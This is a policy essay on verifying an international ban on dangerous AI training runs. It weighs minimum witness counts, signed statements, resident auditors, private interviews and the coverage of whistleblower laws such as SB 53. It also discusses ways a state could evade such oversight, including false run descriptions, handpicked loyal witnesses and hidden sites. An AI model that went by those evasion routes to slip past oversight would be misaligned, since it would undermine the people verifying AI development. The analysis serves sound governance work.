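In 2024, scientists from several countries proposed a red line at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the dangers of AI. It would bar AI systems from improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that it is still unclear what would count as meaningful approval.

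Approval alone may not make someone a witness. In the earlier example of the forbidden hacking run, the approver might see the run described on a form as "routine testing, 4,000 chips, six weeks." A manager who approves 200 jobs in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The red line's requirement of human assistance would help verification more, because someone who helps choose the data would see the working cyberattacks.

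Clymer and colleagues based their recommendations on a two-day workshop with 20 experts. They describe two thresholds. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. OpenAI may be close, since the median respondent to its survey would give up 40 percent of their team for access to the best agents. Clymer and colleagues say that by this point a company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and makes sure they are safe. It should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless it has compelling reasons to trust that AI.

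A person with this understanding would make an excellent witness. But the recommendation applies to companies and doesn't say how many people must understand the work, so a few well-informed executives might satisfy it.

AI agents reach the second threshold when they can rapidly develop catastrophic capabilities with help from only "a handful of people with generic technical skills." Such a project might have five witnesses or fewer. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the company quickly tell its home government about any catastrophic risks. They add that governments could stay informed by interviewing or surveying technical staff. This would help if the company were hiding something from its government, but not if the government had ordered the violation.

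The verifier could test whether approvers understand what they approve. It might ask an approver to explain, without notes or an AI assistant, which model a run started from, what behavior the training rewarded and why the run needed so many chips. If the approver couldn't answer, the approval wouldn't count. In a project with 30 witnesses, this test could turn a token approver into another real witness. But in a project with five, the approver is probably one of the leaders who ordered the run and would pass easily.

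### A minimum number of witnesses

A stricter rule would set a minimum number of people who must know what each large run is for. This hypothetical rule combines the understanding that Clymer and colleagues call for with two of Scher's suggestions: statements from employees in different divisions, and research plans that developers register with the verifier in advance.

Suppose every run above a certain size needs 12 named witnesses from at least four divisions, such as data, training, chip allocation and testing. None of them may manage another. Before the run starts, each witness separately writes down its purpose, starting model, data, number of chips and duration. The project keeps the statements and sends the verifier a hash of each, so that any later change can be detected. During the run, the witnesses may look at its data and settings. The verifier then interviews some of them privately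 and asks whether their statements are still true.

A state that wanted to carry out the hacking run would have three options. It could tell 12 people the truth, when otherwise only three leaders would need to know. It could tell the 12 the run was a routine test, but any of them who opened the data would find the attacks and realize they had signed a false statement. Or it could name 12 people it trusted to keep quiet.

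The verifier could make the third option harder by drawing the names at random from all qualified staff. If 15 of 30 qualified people would never report a violation, the state could fill all 12 places with them, but a random draw would include an average of six people who might report one. If the project has only five qualified people, a random draw wouldn't help, because the state would have to hire seven more and would choose them itself.

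Twelve witnesses are also not many. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 11 percent, compared with 5 percent for five witnesses. Raising that chance to 50 percent would take 69 witnesses at the same rate, or 12 witnesses with about a 5.6 percent chance each.

Knowing the full purpose of a run might make people more likely to report it. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. People who know only a fragment may rarely come forward, or they may come forward but fail, which would keep them out of a sample of successful reports. Either way, a witness who knows the whole purpose is probably more useful than one who has only noticed something odd.

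The rule would also make some violations easier to recognize. Any large run without 12 statements would break the agreement, whatever its purpose. If staff could see the list of registered runs, a technician who noticed 4,000 busy chips and found no matching entry could report a violation without knowing anything about the model. To prevent such a report, the state would need to register the run under a false description, and it would again face the problem of what to tell the 12 people who give the statements.

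### Signed statements

Scher proposes a simpler measure, in which at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Scher bases this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' financial reports each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher notes that the statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

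In a project with 300 witnesses, five signers make up less than 2 percent of them, and all five may sign honestly because compartmentalization has kept them from learning about the violation. The statement would be more useful if it described what each person knew. "I selected the data for this run, and it contains no cyberattacks" is easier to check than "no forbidden research is under way."

The threat of punishment could make people ask questions before they sign the statement, and with 30 witnesses, some signers might learn about the violation that way. If there are only five witnesses, everybody signs, and the statement adds little to what the leaders have already declared. A state that ordered the violation would also be unlikely to prosecute anyone for lying about it.

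Signing a statement can discourage someone from reporting a violation later, because they would have to admit that the statement was false. An agreement could reduce this problem by protecting people from punishment if they correct their statements.

### Resident auditors

Resident auditors would add witnesses whom the inspected party didn't choose. Scher suggests that the verifier place full-time auditors in selected organizations, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Article IX* of MIRI's draft agreement, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the same idea and would place auditors mainly in former AI research organizations and in projects whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

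Inspectors at nuclear power plants are an encouraging but imperfect precedent for auditors in AI projects. A plant inspector works for the same government that licenses the plant and can see much of what matters by walking around. An AI auditor might be a citizen of a rival country, and the evidence of a violation would be in files. The auditor would need access to the records of every large computing job and the right to question staff and AI agents about them.

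On-site auditors add little to a staff of 300, but when there are only five witnesses, the auditors may be the only people in the building who want to expose a violation. Employees who want to report one also wouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled meeting. But in an office of five, everyone would notice who talked to the auditor, so each employee would need regular time alone with the auditor.

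### Private meetings with everyone

The private meetings that Baker and colleagues propose become easier to organize as the staff shrinks. Meeting 300 people for an hour each month would take 300 hours, roughly the work of two full-time interviewers. With a staff of five, one interviewer could meet everyone weekly and have time to learn how the project works.

Each interview also matters more when there are fewer people to interview. Suppose an interviewer has a 5 percent chance of noticing that a particular witness is lying. If 30 people have agreed on a false story, the chance that at least one gives it away is 79 percent. If only five have, it is 23 percent. To reach 79 percent with five, the interviewer would need a 26 percent chance with each. Interviewing the same people again helps less than interviewing new ones would, because somebody who lied well once will probably lie well again.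 But the verifier can ask about new jobs each month, and the five must then keep adding to their story without contradicting each other.

This could make lie detectors more tempting. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. A failed test could at most justify a closer look at the project's records.

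The verifier must also know that it has met everyone. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether each role has about the normal number of employees. Automation will make this check much weaker, since nobody knows how many people a project with the latest agents normally needs. A list of everyone who can give the agents instructions might be a better starting point. The verifier could compare it with door records and the agents' logs.

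Another problem is who else attends the interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from a foreign interrogator, but a researcher is unlikely to reveal a state's violation in front of its officials. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers, which might make a private conversation more acceptable to both sides.

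The verifier could avoid exposing a whistleblower by hiding its follow-up questions among routine checks. If it examined five randomly chosen jobs every month, plus any job a witness had mentioned, the state couldn't easily tell which job had prompted a report.

The table estimates how three of these measures would affect the chance of exposing a violation within a year. The estimates assume, using invented numbers, that each witness has a 1 percent chance of reporting, that private meetings raise this to 3 percent, and that each of two resident auditors has an independent 20 percent chance of discovering the violation.

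| Measure | 300 witnesses | 30 witnesses | 5 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 26% | 5% |
| At least 12 named witnesses | 95% | 26% | 11% |
| Private meetings with all witnesses | Over 99% | 60% | 14% |
| Two resident auditors | 97% | 53% | 39% |
| All three | Over 99% | 74% | 56% |

Meetings and auditors help about equally when there are 30 witnesses, but auditors help most when there are five, because their contribution doesn't depend on how many other people know. That advantage depends heavily on the auditors' skill and access. If each auditor had only a 5 percent chance of discovering the violation, the figure for five witnesses would drop from 39 to 14 percent.

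### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Automation may change who works on AI as well as how many people do. Companies that need fewer researchers may still hire contractors to test models or maintain data centers, and the researchers they dismiss will remember any violations they saw. A law that protects only current employees could therefore cover a smaller share of the witnesses as automation increases.

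California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 protects all employees who report a violation of the law. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether this covers only a small safety team or also, for example, everyone who works on information security.

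SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often use contractors to look for dangerous flaws in their models. An earlier draft covered contractors, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so an engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful federal training run might have no protection under this part of the law.

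SB 53 also seems designed for companies with a fairly large staff. Employers must tell all employees about their rights every year and give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Company officers and directors receive quarterly summaries, and if only five people knew about a run, they could probably guess who had reported it. Retaliation carries a fine of at most $10,000, and a whistleblower can also sue for damages, but these penalties may not deter a company from firing one of the few people who could report a violation.

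The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people, protecting current and former employees and independent contractors whether or not they work on safety. They could report violations of federal law, security failures that might let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers couldn't use contracts to take these rights away.

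Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, but it was still a proposal in August 2026. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Congress could also weaken California's rules. A draft bill from two members of the House would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The effect on SB 53 would depend on whether the final text exempted whistleblower protections.

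The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including self-employed workers and the staff of contractors and suppliers. LawAI notes that it also extends to family members, which could matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The directive applies to breaches of EU law, so the EU would have to write an AI agreement into its own law before people who reported breaches of it could be protected.

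| Law or proposal | Are contractors protected? | Are non-safety staff protected? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Yes for violations of law, but perhaps not for other catastrophic risks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes, for breaches of EU law |

The American texts also don't mention an international verifier. They protect people who report to American authorities or inside the company. According to LawAI, trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets to report a suspected crime only if they tell an American official or a lawyer in confidence. An engineer who told an international verifier about a secret training run could therefore face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Countries that joined an agreement would need to change such laws before asking their engineers to speak to the verifier.

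### Cost, loyalty and evasion

The direct cost of keeping people informed would be modest. If 12 witnesses each spent a day on each of 50 large runs a year, the work would take 600 days, or roughly three full-time jobs. That is a lot of time for a team of 15, but the salaries would be very small compared with the price of thousands of chips. Keeping the witnesses interested would be harder. People whose only duty is to understand the agents' work may start to copy the agents' summaries, leaving the project with 12 witnesses who don't understand the work themselves.

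A more serious problem is that informing more people makes secrets harder to protect. A foreign spy could bribe any of them, and Clymer and colleagues themselves recommend strong protection against theft by insiders. Informing people and protecting secrets conflict less if witnesses learn only a training run's purpose, data and size. They don't need the details of the training method, which are probably worth more to a rival.

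Handpicked loyal staff are the hardest problem. A state could satisfy the minimum by appointing 12 officers who believe the violation serves their country. Random selection and outside auditors would help, but only if the state accepted them. Scher also proposes that world leaders publicly call taking part in forbidden research a serious offense, even if a superior orders it. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Their answers became a long record of past abuses, later called the "family jewels." This suggests that loyal people will report misconduct when their own leader asks. But Schlesinger was new to the agency and was asking mostly about what his predecessors had done, while a leader who had ordered a violation would have no reason to ask sincerely.

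A secret project would ignore all these rules. Strict rules for declared projects might encourage a state to violate the treaty at a hidden site instead, even though the people who built and ran the site could report it.
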